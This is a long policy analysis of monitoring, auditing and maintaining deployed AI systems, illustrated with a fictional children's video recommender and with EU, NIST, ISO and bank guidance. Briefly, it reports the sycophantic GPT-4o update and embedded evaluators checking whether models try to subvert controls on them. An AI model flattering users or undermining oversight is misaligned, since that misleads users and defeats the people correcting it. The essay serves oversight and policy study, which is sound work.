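The first row's answer for the AI Act is open to dispute because the Act doesn't define "continue to learn". A lawyer could argue that a model retrained overnight in batches doesn't learn in use. The company would then have to rely on the general definition, under which a change it foresaw in the first assessment is not substantial.

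The case in the last row is more worrying. The deceptive thumbnails appeared without anyone modifying the system, so neither law would require a new approval. Both laws cover such cases only through duties that apply after release, such as monitoring.

### Yearly audits of very large platforms

The EU's Digital Services Act covers recommenders directly. It applies its strictest rules to platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, including YouTube, TikTok and Instagram. Under Article 37, each must pay for an independent audit at least once a year. The auditor must not have sold the platform related services in the previous twelve months, and the platform must give it access to all relevant data and premises. The auditor's opinion is positive, positive with comments or negative, and the platform publishes the report without its confidential parts.

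The auditor checks whether the platform has met its legal duties, several of which concern minors. Article 28 requires a high level of privacy, safety and security for them. Article 34 requires the platform to assess the serious risks that its service creates, including risks to minors. The platform must repeat this assessment every year, and also before it introduces a feature that is likely to have a critical impact on those risks. Under the Act, the outside audit can wait for its yearly date even when the platform introduces such a feature.

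A service with 100,000 children would have to be 450 times as large for these audits to apply. So none of the three laws would require anyone outside the fictional company to examine its recommender after a change.

The opinions also have limited meaning for parents, because the Act does not require auditors to measure how often children see violent videos. A platform could receive a positive opinion without anyone having measured this. The European Commission, which supervises the largest platforms, can also investigate them itself, separately from the yearly audits. In February 2026, one such investigation led it to the preliminary conclusion that TikTok had not adequately assessed how features such as endless scrolling, autoplay and personalised recommendations could harm its users, including minors.

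### By date or by event

An auditor can return on a fixed date or when something has changed. The case for auditing after changes rests on four premises: an audit's evidence applies only to the conditions the auditor examined, some changes take a system outside those conditions, someone can recognise such changes when they happen, and auditors have the resources to respond to each one. If all four are true, a fixed schedule wastes money on audits when no such change has happened and delays them when one has.

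The sepsis alert supports the first two, because no study of Michigan's patients in 2019 could have covered the pandemic. The GPT-4o update shows a developer's own changes can also make earlier evidence outdated.

The weakest premise is that somebody will recognise the change. An operator that has to pay for an audit has a reason to call a change minor. A change can also go unnoticed because the version number stays the same when uploaders change their methods, or because a rate rises by 1 per cent a night, too little to stand out on any single night.

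The cost of new audits is a problem only if too many kinds of event require one. An operator with 365 releases a year cannot conduct a two-week audit after each. But operators rarely change a model's target, add a kind of input or admit a new age group, so they could afford an audit after each of these changes. They could also afford one when the measured rate of unsuitable recommendations passes a set limit.

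Audits on fixed dates don't depend on anyone noticing that something has changed. But they work well only if the interval between them is short compared with the time a fault takes to do serious harm. If uploaders start getting 90 violent videos a day past the classifier at a random point in the year, the next yearly audit is six months away on average, and about 16,000 videos will get through before it. The operator also mustn't be able to prepare for the audit. A company that knows the date could lower its blocking threshold the week before and raise it again afterwards, although an auditor who checked stored records from random days would probably find out.

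It makes sense to use both a yearly date and a list of events, because their weaknesses differ. The yearly date limits how long an unrecognised change can last, and the list brings the auditor in sooner when somebody recognises one. However, the operator still usually hears of an event first and decides whether it counts. An auditor who is always present might hear of it too.

### Assessors inside AI companies

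In September 2026, the AI company Anthropic promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company with access similar to an employee's. Anthropic announced in October that the first team came from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). Anthropic gave six METR employees equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can't veto the evaluators' reports but can require redactions in narrow categories.

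METR had started in August. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, doing the work of about two and a half full-time people. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

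The limits on publication were wider than the October announcement suggests. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and disclose which depended on redacted evidence. Readers therefore know how much is missing but have to trust METR's reading of it.

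METR's access produced a conclusion that Anthropic might not have published by itself. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from its models as of 15 July were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Such a threshold is an event trigger, and this disagreement is a reason not to let the operator alone decide whether it has been crossed. METR published the review on 5 November, 113 days after the date it covers.

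In September, before these reports appeared, Gyges (2026) answered no to the question in the essay's title, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* The essay argues that METR is understaffed, has close social ties to AI companies, and has only the authority Anthropic gives it, which Anthropic can revoke. METR's willingness to publish an unwelcome finding weakens the complaint about independence. The complaint about authority still stands because METR depends on Anthropic's consent, whereas an auditor under the Digital Services Act has a legal right to the platform's data.

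Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, raises a different objection, that it is too early to talk about auditing. There are no settled methods for measuring whether an advanced AI system might try to undermine human control, and companies don't make structured claims that an auditor could confirm or refute. The objection is weaker for a video service, because an auditor with enough reviewers can test a claim such as "fewer than 1 in 10,000 recommendations are unsuitable."

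OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised "employee-like access" in September. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, named four organisations: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Their access is narrower than Altman promised. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, as saying that none of the assessors could read the company's internal chat. If an employee OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more people and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes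 the programme because nobody forced OpenAI to start it, but judges that it doesn't fulfil Altman's promise.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the most detailed terms. For six weeks from early December, Transluce's staff can examine a handful of OpenAI's models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, and some of its own alignment tests. OpenAI approves the staff, decides on requests for more access and can ask for redactions. Transluce may not publish results about internal-only models, so it couldn't warn the public if it found that an unreleased version behaved worse than the one in use. A safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full report. Transluce can publish which requests OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions.

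Apollo Research agreed to send six people for four months to investigate whether models try to subvert the controls on them. Its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes work across training, testing and internal use. Apollo and OpenAI soon disagreed about the scope. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit*, quotes Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, as saying that OpenAI had reduced the scope to "one part of one model's training". OpenAI called this a mischaracterisation. In EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026), researchers at Nightingale said the limits could prevent Apollo from reaching a definitive finding.

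Both pilots also have an end date. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow theirs with a broader assessment in early 2027 but have not settled the details. Neither agreement guarantees that an assessor will be available when OpenAI next changes a model.

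## Why official guidance on maintenance is thin

People who monitor deployed systems are also troubled by the lack of standards that OpenAI cited for outside assessments. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) collected their views in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (NIST AI 800-4), a report for the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US agency that develops technical standards and guidance. The report found wide agreement that monitoring is necessary, but no settled methods or even vocabulary for doing it.

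### What practitioners told NIST

NIST held three online workshops in April and May 2025. Federal agencies sent 33 specialists to one, 26 outside experts came to another, and 157 people from companies, universities and other organisations attended the largest. The report gives the total as more than 250, although these figures add up to 216. The researchers also collected 87 papers, starting with 23 and following their citations. Two reviewers then sorted the participants' remarks and extracts from the papers by theme, which produced six categories of monitoring. For the fictional video service, they could cover questions like these:

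- Functionality: does the suitability classifier still block 98 per cent of unsuitable uploads?
- Operations: do all the servers score new uploads promptly?
- Human factors: do parents understand why a video appeared?
- Security: are uploaders testing thumbnails to see which get through?
- Compliance: does the service obey the law and its own rules?
- Large-scale impacts: what is the service doing to children in general?

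The categories provide a shared vocabulary but don't specify what an operator should measure. A violent video behind a familiar thumbnail could fall under functionality, security or large-scale impacts, and Rao and colleagues acknowledge that the categories overlap.

Under every category, participants reported a lack of trusted guidelines. One said, "It's often unclear what exactly to monitor and how." Others asked whether anyone had set a performance baseline, and how far a system should depart from it before someone acts. They were also unsure what to do after an alarm. Some wanted more attention to feedback loops between people and AI systems. One pointed out that it matters who uses a system, giving children as an example.

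The report leaves the most basic questions open, including who should monitor a system, who has to repair it when something goes wrong, and whether the amount of monitoring should depend on the risk. Participants asked whether "continuous" monitoring really means continuous, whether a date or an event should trigger a new evaluation, and how monitoring differs from an audit.

The report has limits as evidence. It records opinions and doesn't test any monitoring method. Nobody recorded the workshops, so the quotations come from notes. It focuses on generative AI, such as chatbots, although the researchers consider their findings relevant to other systems. People who attend a workshop on monitoring may be more likely than others to think that the field needs guidance. Some of what they want may already exist. Rao and colleagues cite Kemell and colleagues, who suggest that useful research may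 go by another name. Even so, if specialists can't find guidance or don't trust it, an ordinary operator will probably do no better.

### What the main texts require

NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, published in January 2023, is voluntary. It calls on organisations to monitor how a system behaves in production, under a plan that covers user feedback, incidents, changes and retirement. It also calls on them to decide who is responsible and how often to review their risk management. An appendix warns that AI systems may need maintenance more often than ordinary software because of drift. But the framework doesn't specify a metric, a threshold or an interval.

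ISO/IEC 42001, also from 2023, is the international standard for managing AI within an organisation, and outside auditors can certify compliance with it. Clause 9.1 requires the organisation to decide what to monitor and how, when to measure, and when to analyse the results. A control in the annex requires it to document how it will handle monitoring, repairs, updates and support. Top management assigns the responsibilities.

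Suppose the video company decides that one employee will watch ten recommended videos every January. It has now settled what to monitor, how and when, and who will do it. If 1 per cent of recommendations are unsuitable, the employee has a 90 per cent chance of finding none. A good auditor could object, because Clause 9.1 requires methods that give valid results, but the standard sets no minimum sample size for the auditor to cite.

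ISO/IEC 5338, the life-cycle standard, covers retraining and drift, but it too leaves intervals and rollback thresholds to the organisation.

The EU's AI Act is binding law. Article 72 requires the provider of a high-risk system, usually its developer, to check whether the system still complies with the Act by collecting and analysing performance data throughout its lifetime. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 72* reproduces a sentence from the original version that extends this monitoring, where relevant, to interactions with other AI systems. That would suit a service like the fictional one, where a threshold that worked with the old classifier can fail with an improved one. The deployer, the organisation that uses the system, must also monitor it and report risks to the provider.

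Other articles come closer to specifying maintenance. Article 13 requires the instructions for a high-risk system to state what maintenance it needs and how often. Article 15 requires them to declare its accuracy and the metrics used. The provider must therefore commit to a metric and a maintenance interval, but the Act lets it choose both.

Under Article 15, developers of high-risk systems that continue to learn must also eliminate or reduce "as far as possible" the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs, and must address any such feedback loops with suitable measures. The rule includes no way to measure a loop. In the watch-time recursion, an inspector could ask for an estimate of β, which measures how strongly a prediction affects viewing, but the Act sets no limit on it. The inspector would also have to decide whether ranking a gripping violent video first counts as "biased",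 since the prediction of its watch time may be accurate.

The Act sets exact figures for other matters. A provider must report a serious incident within 15 days of learning of it, or sooner in the most serious cases, and must keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months. The Act does not specify how many cases the provider must check to notice an incident.

### The AI Act's changing timetable

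Most of these duties don't apply yet. The rules for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring and credit, were due to start on 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which took effect a few days before that date, postponed them to 2 December 2027. It also postponed the rules for high-risk AI built into regulated products, from August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

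Part of the reason is the European standards, which are meant to turn the AI Act's general requirements into procedures a company can follow. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* explains that lawmakers wanted companies to have the standards and official guidelines before the high-risk rules took effect. Existing international standards may not fill the gap. Rao and colleagues cite López-Dávila's complaint that the ISO standards and the Act define an AI system differently.

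A compulsory template for monitoring plans could have supplied some of the missing detail. The 2024 version of Article 72, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Chapter IX*, required the European Commission to adopt one by 2 February 2026, listing what each plan must include. The Commission then proposed dropping the harmonised plan to give providers more flexibility, and the 2026 regulation reworded the article. The Commission has also been preparing guidelines on post-market monitoring, which can be as detailed as a template but don't bind providers in the same way.

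The start date for monitoring is less clear. Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for high-risk AI systems* lists the duties to monitor and to report serious incidents as applicable since 2 August 2026. But the monitoring is meant to check compliance with requirements that start in December 2027 at the earliest, so until then a provider may have to monitor a system with few requirements to check it against.

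### The case for flexible rules

Engineers have plenty of advice on monitoring. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Barnett and colleagues, 2025) reviews 136 sources, 100 of them academic and 36 from blogs, company papers and similar material. Commercial and free monitoring tools are also widely available. The video company could use published methods to work out how many recommendations to review, track the results on a CUSUM chart and correct its automated judge's mistakes.

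There is also a good argument against putting fixed numbers in official texts. Suppose a regulator had ruled that a classifier's accuracy may not fall by more than 5 points. The drop caused by the rise in toy films would have broken this rule, although most of the extra errors were harmless videos that the classifier blocked. The deceptive thumbnails did more harm, but the rule would have allowed them. A bad limit can be worse than none if the company works to meet it and stops checking for other problems.

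But the available advice is uneven. The 2025 review found that methods for monitoring drift and performance are much more mature than methods for monitoring responsible use, including safety and fairness. Parents care more about safety than about drift. The review also found that the literature often overlooks the difficulties practitioners face. Engineering advice is also optional, so a company can read all 136 sources and still decide that ten videos a year are enough, and a parent or inspector couldn't use a blog post to make it do more.

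### Where the 9 per cent figure comes from

A review of the public summaries for 692 AI devices that the FDA authorised between 1995 and 2023 found that 62 of the summaries, or 9.0 per cent, contained a prospective study for post-market surveillance, one that would follow the device in use. The figure is often used to show how little monitoring takes place. Dolin and colleagues cite the review when they write that only 9 per cent of AI health tools registered with the FDA include a plan for surveillance after deployment, but the review counted only prospective studies.

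A manufacturer can have a monitoring plan without running such a study, and the public summary may leave out either one. The summaries exist mainly to support the FDA's decision. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices*, which examined devices from almost the same period, found that most summaries lacked basic information such as the design or timing of the study behind them. The 9 per cent therefore measures what manufacturers and the FDA disclosed, and it doesn't show that the other 91 per cent of devices went unmonitored.

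About 70 per cent of the 692 summaries described a performance study done before authorisation, and far fewer covered surveillance after release. A hospital that relied on these summaries would usually not learn how anyone would detect a decline in the device's performance.

Reports of harm don't make up for this. *Benefit-Risk Reporting* found reported adverse events for 5.2 per cent of devices and recalls for 5.8 per cent, both lower than for comparable devices without AI. These rates aren't reassuring, because the reports are poor. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* examined the FDA's database of adverse events and found a lot of missing, vague or misleading information. The database had nothing on whether a model's training data represented the patients it was used on. Someone who suspected drift could not have confirmed it from these records.

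### What bank supervisors asked for

Like other operators, banks use models for very different purposes, such as deciding who gets a loan, detecting fraud and estimating losses in a crisis. They too wait a long time for some outcomes and buy models from outside suppliers. Even so, *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), known as SR 11-7, was more definite about maintenance than the AI texts are. The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, issued it with the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), another bank supervisor.

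Banks were to review every model at least once a year to check whether it was working as intended. They were to compare its forecasts with what later happened. If the results consistently fell outside limits the bank had set in advance, the bank was to adjust, recalibrate or rebuild the model. The checkers were generally to be people who hadn't developed the model and had no stake in the outcome, and they needed enough influence to bring about changes. Each bank was also to keep a list of its models, including those recently retired.

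The guidance let the bank choose the metric and the limit, but an examiner could still check a great deal. If the video company had had similar guidance, it might have set a written limit in January of 0.75 per cent unsuitable recommendations. An examiner who found a rate of 1 per cent in June could then have asked what the company had done about it. The company could not have replied that 1 per cent was within its tolerance, because its written limit was lower.

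In April 2026, the supervisors replaced this guidance with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). The new text keeps most of the ideas, including monitoring and independent challenge, but drops the annual review. The frequency of checks now depends on the model, how often it changes and practical constraints. The guidance is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets and excludes generative AI and AI agents. It states that failing to follow it will not lead to supervisory criticism, although supervisors can still act against illegal or unsafe practices.

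| Text | Metric | Threshold | Interval | Who is responsible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST framework, 2023 | Organisation chooses | Organisation chooses | Organisation chooses | Organisation assigns roles |
| ISO/IEC 42001, 2023 | Organisation chooses | Organisation chooses | Organisation chooses | Top management assigns roles |
| ISO/IEC 5338 | Organisation chooses | Organisation chooses | Organisation chooses | Organisation |
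| AI Act | Provider chooses and declares | Provider chooses | Provider chooses and declares | Provider, with duties for the deployer |
| Federal Reserve, 2011 | Bank chooses | Bank sets it in advance | At least yearly | Bank, with independent reviewers |
| Federal Reserve, 2026 | Bank chooses | Bank chooses | Bank chooses | Bank, with sufficiently independent reviewers |

The 2011 guidance shows that supervisors can write a more definite text for very different models and keep it in force for fifteen years. It isn't evidence that yearly reviews improved those models, because neither version reports results. A yearly review alone would also be far too slow for a predictor that changes every night. The 2011 guidance addressed this by also requiring ongoing monitoring.

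### Do the usual explanations hold?

The most common explanation for thin guidance is that AI systems differ too much. Participants in NIST's workshops complained that every use needs its own metrics, which makes it hard to build shared tools. The wait before a prediction can be checked also varies. The video company can check its watch-time forecasts within minutes, while a lender may wait years to learn whether a borrower defaults.

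This explains why no text sets one accuracy threshold for everybody, but not why so few require each operator to set its own threshold before deployment, keep it on record and have an independent person check it. Bank models also differ widely, so supervisors prescribed the procedure and let the banks set the numbers. The AI Act does some of this by requiring providers to declare their metrics and maintenance intervals.

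Another explanation is that the technology changes too fast. Rao and colleagues cite Manheim and colleagues, who expect standards written today will probably be inadequate within a year. The bank supervisors gave a similar reason for excluding generative AI and agents, which they called "novel and rapidly evolving". American Banker's *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, an opinion article, gives the same explanation for the exclusion but argues that banks still have to govern these tools. In April the supervisors also announced plans to ask for information on banks' use of AI, including generative AI, according to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026).

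The speed at which AI changes is a good explanation for why chatbots and agents lack detailed rules. Nobody had a release test for sycophancy ready when GPT-4o needed one, and a list of required tests written the year before would probably have omitted it. But speed doesn't explain well why guidance is thin for systems like the watch-time predictor, because engineers have known for decades that such models get worse as the world changes. The 2026 bank guidance still covers these older models, including ordinary statistical models and AI that is neither generative nor agentic, yet it is looser than the earlier version. Fast change is also less of a problem for rules about who checks a model and how often, which go out of date more slowly than a list of tests.

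Responsibility for a system often lies with several organisations. Suppose the video company had bought its suitability classifier from a supplier. The supplier could retrain it but would not see the company's uploads, and the company could not inspect it. If a new version no longer suited the company's threshold and let violent clips through, each side could blame the other. Participants in the workshops described similar problems with applications built on other companies' models.

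Divided responsibility makes monitoring harder, but a rule can still assign the work. The 2011 bank guidance applied equally to purchased models, so a bank could not use its supplier as an excuse. Under the 2026 version, a bank should still monitor a purchased model's results even if the supplier withholds its code, data or methods. The AI Act divides the duties between provider and deployer. Assigning duties works less well for models whose parameters anyone can download, because the developer may not know who is using them and, as one participant put it, they are "impossible to retract".

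Missing labels are a more serious obstacle, because an official performance threshold is of little use if operators can't measure performance. Dolin and colleagues note that labels in medicine are often late, expensive or unavailable. With generative AI, there may be no single correct answer to compare an output with. In other cases, the obstacle is mainly cost. A person can judge whether a video is suitable for a four-year-old by watching it, but reviewing the monthly sample of 4,700 recommendations would be roughly one full-time job. A regulator could require that of a large platform, but the same requirement might force a service with three employees to close.

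Guidance can also specify what to do when measurement is impossible. Under the 2011 text, a bank that lacked the data to validate a model properly was expected to pay more attention to the model's limitations, inform senior management and consider restricting the model's use. The video company could similarly keep a new format out of recommendations until its reviewers had sampled it. None of the AI texts in the table contains a comparable rule for missing labels.

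The last explanation is that operators have little reason to want firm guidance. Participants in NIST's workshops said that customers don't want to pay extra for monitoring, that companies have few incentives to report incidents, and that competition rewards speed. Information about failures can also expose a company to lawsuits. These are opinions, but they fit what is known about optional measures. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* found that only 16.7 per cent of the 168 AI devices authorised in 2024 reported a pre-approved plan for changes, even though such a plan can spare the manufacturer later applications. However, it suggests that manufacturers were unsure how to put such plans into practice, which would mean that thin guidance was part of the cause.

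The change in the bank guidance also fits the incentive explanation but doesn't prove it. The supervisors write that the revision reflects industry feedback, their own experience and advances in modelling. Banks may have lobbied against a useful requirement, or fifteen years of yearly reviews may have shown that checking minor models so often was a waste of time. The published text doesn't identify which models the reviews had helped with, so an outsider can't judge between these explanations.

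Unlike the other causes of thin guidance, poor incentives would remain even with better methods. A bank whose credit model fails loses some of its own money, so it has a reason to look for faults even without a supervisor. In the earlier example, by contrast, the video company's viewing figures rose while its share of unsuitable recommendations doubled. The company would have had to pay reviewers to discover a problem that was making it money.

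## What a maintenance standard would have to require

If the video company loses money by looking for harm, a standard that lets it decide whether to look will change little. The standard has to require records and tests that an inspector can check without relying on the company's claims. Eight requirements follow from the failures described so far. The cost estimates are illustrative and assume a reviewer costs $25 an hour and needs two minutes per video.

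### Baseline, version record, monitors and release gate

A written baseline states, before release, how the system should behave and what it must never do. Without one, a video company can treat a rise in viewing as success even if unsuitable recommendations have doubled. An inspector can ask for the dated document, then have two people read it and judge the same fifty videos. If they often disagree about which videos are unsuitable, the baseline is too vague to enforce. Writing it takes a few days, but the larger burden on the company is that it can no longer change what counts as acceptable after a bad month.

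The version record has to cover the data, the model and the settings, because a fault can come from any of them, as when the old blocking threshold no longer suited a new classifier. To test the record, an inspector can pick a past night at random and ask the company to rerun that night's version on stored uploads. The results should match the original ones. If each nightly predictor is one gigabyte and storage costs 2 cents per gigabyte a month, keeping a year of them costs about $7 a month. Children's viewing histories are a harder problem because the company shouldn't keep them indefinitely. It would have to delete them after a fixed period and keep only the models and a summary of the data.

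A system can keep running normally while it gets worse, so a standard would have to require monitors, each with a metric, a sample size, a threshold and a named person who must act on an alarm. Much of this is already in ETSI's *Continuous Auditing Based Conformity Assessment for AI-enabled systems* (2026), a specification from one of Europe's official standards bodies. It requires a named owner with the authority to spend money on a risk, a stated frequency for every check, a justification for every threshold and a description of each measurement's uncertainty. An inspector can watch part of the sample again and ask the named person what happened after the last alarm. Reviewing 200 recommendations a day costs about $61,000 a year.

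A release gate addresses failures like the GPT-4o update, where no test covered the behaviour that went wrong. The company should log which versions failed and why. If all 365 releases in a year pass, either the versions are very good or the gate is very weak, and an inspector can find out which by submitting a deliberately bad version. Reviewing 100 videos before each nightly release costs about $30,000 a year and delays good versions' release to children by a few hours.

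### Rollback, re-audit, incidents and retirement

OpenAI needed about 24 hours to roll back its sycophantic model. A standard should require the operator to rehearse a rollback, and an inspector can ask for an unannounced rehearsal and time it. The operator also needs a written condition for stopping the system when neither the old version nor the new one is acceptable. Rehearsals take a few hours of engineers' time, while a real stop could lose the company much of its viewing.

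The standard would have to list the changes that trigger a re-audit, so that the company can't call every change minor. An inspector can compare the version record with the list and see whether, for example, the company changed the predictor's target without an audit. The list has to be short because each audit is assumed to cost $20,000.

Incident reports let others learn from a failure. Without them, a company that discovers a violent format can protect only its own users, although the same uploaders may be active on other services. Regulators can also check the reports against complaints from parents. Each report has to state how many videos the company reviewed. If 0.5 per cent of videos are unsuitable, a company that reviews 200 a day finds about 365 unsuitable ones a year, and a company that reviews 20 a day finds about 37. A regulator that saw only the totals would think the less careful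 company was safer. Reporting takes staff time and may expose the company to lawsuits.

Operators also need a rule for retiring old models. More than 100 health care organisations were still using Epic's original sepsis model three years after its replacement came out. A European training text for engineers, *Continuous validation, re-evaluation, decommissioning*, recommends planning a system's retirement before building it. Its checklist includes warning everyone who relies on the system, recording its final performance, running old and new versions side by side for a while and deleting personal data. Engineers must also find every program that still uses the old model's output. An inspector can ask for the final report and the deletion log. Most of the cost is engineers' time.

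### A maintenance file for the video service

The file below puts these requirements together. All names and numbers are invented.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Use | Recommends videos to 100,000 children aged 3 to 7, who watch a million recommended videos a day |
| Owner | Ana Novak, head of child safety, who can stop recommendations on her own authority |
| Acceptable | At most 0.75% of recommended videos unsuitable, overall and in each language (rate in January: 0.5%) |
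| Forbidden | Recommending any of 400 violent or sexual clips in the must-block set, or an altered copy of one |
| Version record | Model, target, threshold, input code and data summary for every release, kept for three years; viewing histories kept for 90 days |
| Daily monitor | 200 random recommendations; alarm when the CUSUM reaches 6; detects a doubling in about 11 days; one false alarm in about 580 days; Novak responds within 24 hours |
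| Complaints | After three complaints about similar videos in one day, reviewers watch all such videos that day |
| Gate for the classifier | Blocks the whole must-block set; no language gets worse; reviewers watch videos on which old and new versions disagree |
| Gate for the nightly predictor | Reviewers watch 100 recommendations that only the new version makes; four unsuitable ones block the release |
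| Rollback | To any version from the past 30 days, within 30 minutes; rehearsal every quarter |
| Stop condition | Only hand-checked videos if an alarm stays unexplained for 48 hours, no version passes the must-block set, or daily reviews lapse for three days |
| Re-audit | Every January; before a new target, kind of input or age group; after two alarms within 90 days |
| Incidents | Report to the regulator within 72 hours, then a second report on cause and remedy |
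| Retirement | Old classifier off within 30 days of its replacement's release; service closes after 90 days under the stop condition; file kept for a year afterwards |

The daily monitor and the nightly gate require ten hours of viewing a day, which costs about $91,000 a year. One audit brings the total to $111,000, or $1.11 per child, not counting engineers' time.

### A violent format that imitates a cartoon

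Suppose on 1 March, uploaders start publishing violent videos that imitate a popular cartoon, with the same thumbnails and titles. The classifier passes them, and the predictor ranks them highly from the first day because the cartoon is popular. The share of unsuitable recommendations doubles to 1 per cent, so children see an extra 5,000 unsuitable videos a day.

The nightly gate doesn't catch this because the old and new predictors both recommend the clips. The must-block set doesn't catch it either, because it contains only clips the company already knows about.

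Complaints may be the fastest signal. If parents report one showing in a thousand, about five complaints arrive on the first day, and reviewers watch the clips that afternoon. But small children often watch alone, and if nobody complains, the daily monitor raises an alarm after about 11 days, by which time children have seen some 55,000 extra unsuitable videos. Novak can then hold every upload with that cartoon's thumbnail until a person has watched it, add the clips to the must-block set and report the incident.

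The company could detect the change sooner by reviewing more recommendations. If it reviewed 1,000 a day with the same rate of false alarms, the average delay would fall to about three days and the extra showings to about 15,000. The monitor's cost would rise from $61,000 to $304,000 a year. A standard can require the company to publish this trade-off, but somebody still has to decide how many extra showings are acceptable.

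The file works much less well if the new format appears only in Polish recommendations, which are a tenth of the total. The Polish rate then doubles to 1 per cent, which exceeds the written limit, but the overall rate rises only to 0.55 per cent. The daily monitor would take about 260 days on average to raise an alarm, unless the company also sampled Polish recommendations separately.

### An update that raises watch time and harm together

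Suppose that on 10 June the nightly retraining produces a predictor that raises average viewing by 3 per cent but also raises the share of unsuitable recommendations from 0.5 to 0.8 per cent. Only one recommendation in twenty differs from the previous version's.

All the additional harm must come from the twentieth of recommendations that the update changes. An overall rise of 0.3 percentage points means a rise of 0.3/0.05 = 6 points among these, from 0.5 to 6.5 per cent unsuitable. If reviewers watch 100 of the changed recommendations and block the release when at least four are unsuitable, they will block it about 90 per cent of the time, before any child is affected. When updates are harmless and only 0.5 per cent of their changed recommendations are unsuitable, this check blocks one by mistake less than once a year. A random sample of 100 from all the new version's recommendations would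 contain 0.8 unsuitable videos on average instead of 0.5, a difference far too small to notice.

In the other 10 per cent of cases, the company releases the faulty version. The next night's gate probably won't catch the fault, because it compares the new version with one that already has the same fault. The daily monitor takes about 25 days to raise an alarm, and by then children have seen about 75,000 extra unsuitable videos. The company could reduce this risk by also comparing a version each week with the one the auditor examined in January.

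Slow change is harder to catch. If every update raises the unsuitable share by 1 per cent of its current value, hardly any nightly update will fail the gate. The daily monitor would typically raise an alarm after roughly seven weeks, when the share has reached about 0.8 per cent. The file would miss any harm that its baseline doesn't mention, such as recommendations that keep children awake.

### Rules for process and rules for outcomes

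Most entries in the file are process rules, which prescribe what the company does, such as keeping a record, reviewing a sample or rehearsing a rollback. The 0.75 per cent limit and the must-block set are outcome rules, which restrict the result but not the method.

Process rules are easier to inspect. An inspector can check in a day whether the company reviewed 200 videos on each day of the past year, even if the harm is too rare to measure well. These rules also work where nobody agrees on an acceptable rate of harm. But the company can complete every step and still show children violent videos, and it may have to keep following a step that no longer helps.

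Outcome rules address what parents care about, and they let a company find cheaper methods, such as a small library of hand-picked videos. But compliance is expensive to verify, because showing that a harm is very rare can take tens of thousands of reviews. Violations can also be detected only after children have seen the videos.

A sensible standard would apply the process rules to every system and require each operator to set its own outcome limits. This leaves a loophole, because the video company could set its limit at 5 per cent. One of ETSI's worked examples has the same problem. A company allows detected personal data in up to 0.5 per cent of a customer-service assistant's outputs and log entries, arguing that detection tools make zero impractical. An auditor can confirm that the company justified its choice, but the specification sets no maximum. Where people can judge the harm easily,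 as with violence in videos for small children, a regulator should set one.

### What existing proposals contain

In announcing its specification, ETSI (2026) argued that one-time audits are no longer enough for systems that change through updates and retraining. The specification therefore requires an assessment whenever the operator deploys a new model, at stated intervals, and after events such as significant drift. If the results miss their thresholds, the system's conformity status must change or lapse. The operator can do the assessment itself, bring in an outside body or seek certification.

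This is the closest of these proposals to a maintenance standard, but it doesn't require a tested rollback, a stop condition or a retirement plan. Its drift example also shows how a company could comply and still monitor the wrong thing. A model forecasts a shop's sales, and the company tracks the population stability index, which compares the old and new shares of each kind of input:

PSI = Σ (new share − old share) · ln(new share / old share).

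The index reaches 0.27, above the company's limit of 0.20, so the company declares the system temporarily non-conformant and plans to retrain it on recent data and update how it scales its inputs. For the video service, the index would be a poor measure of harm. It reaches 0.4 · ln 5 − 0.4 · ln(0.5/0.9) ≈ 0.88 when toy films grow from 10 to 50 per cent of uploads, but it is zero for the deceptive thumbnails, which do more harm. ETSI lets the operator choose a better metric, so this is a fault of the example more than of the method. There is little evidence that the method works. Knoblauch and Shrestha (2025) tried it on one system, which answers questions about medical images, and applied only part of the guidelines they had chosen.

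Inspection items for retraining also exist. *A Study on Functional Requirements and Inspection Items for AI System Change* (Moon and Ahn, 2024) presents checklists based partly on South Korean guidelines. Nine experts helped draw them up, and 27 people then rated the items. Eight items cover whether an operator has methods for monitoring and retraining. The published sample item calls for regular retraining, such as monthly, quarterly or yearly. The video company retrains its predictor every night, so it would pass even on the night when retraining made the recommendations more harmful. The ratings for the eight items had a Cronbach's alpha of 0.895, which means that people who rated one item highly tended to rate the others highly as well, but doesn't show that the items make systems safer.

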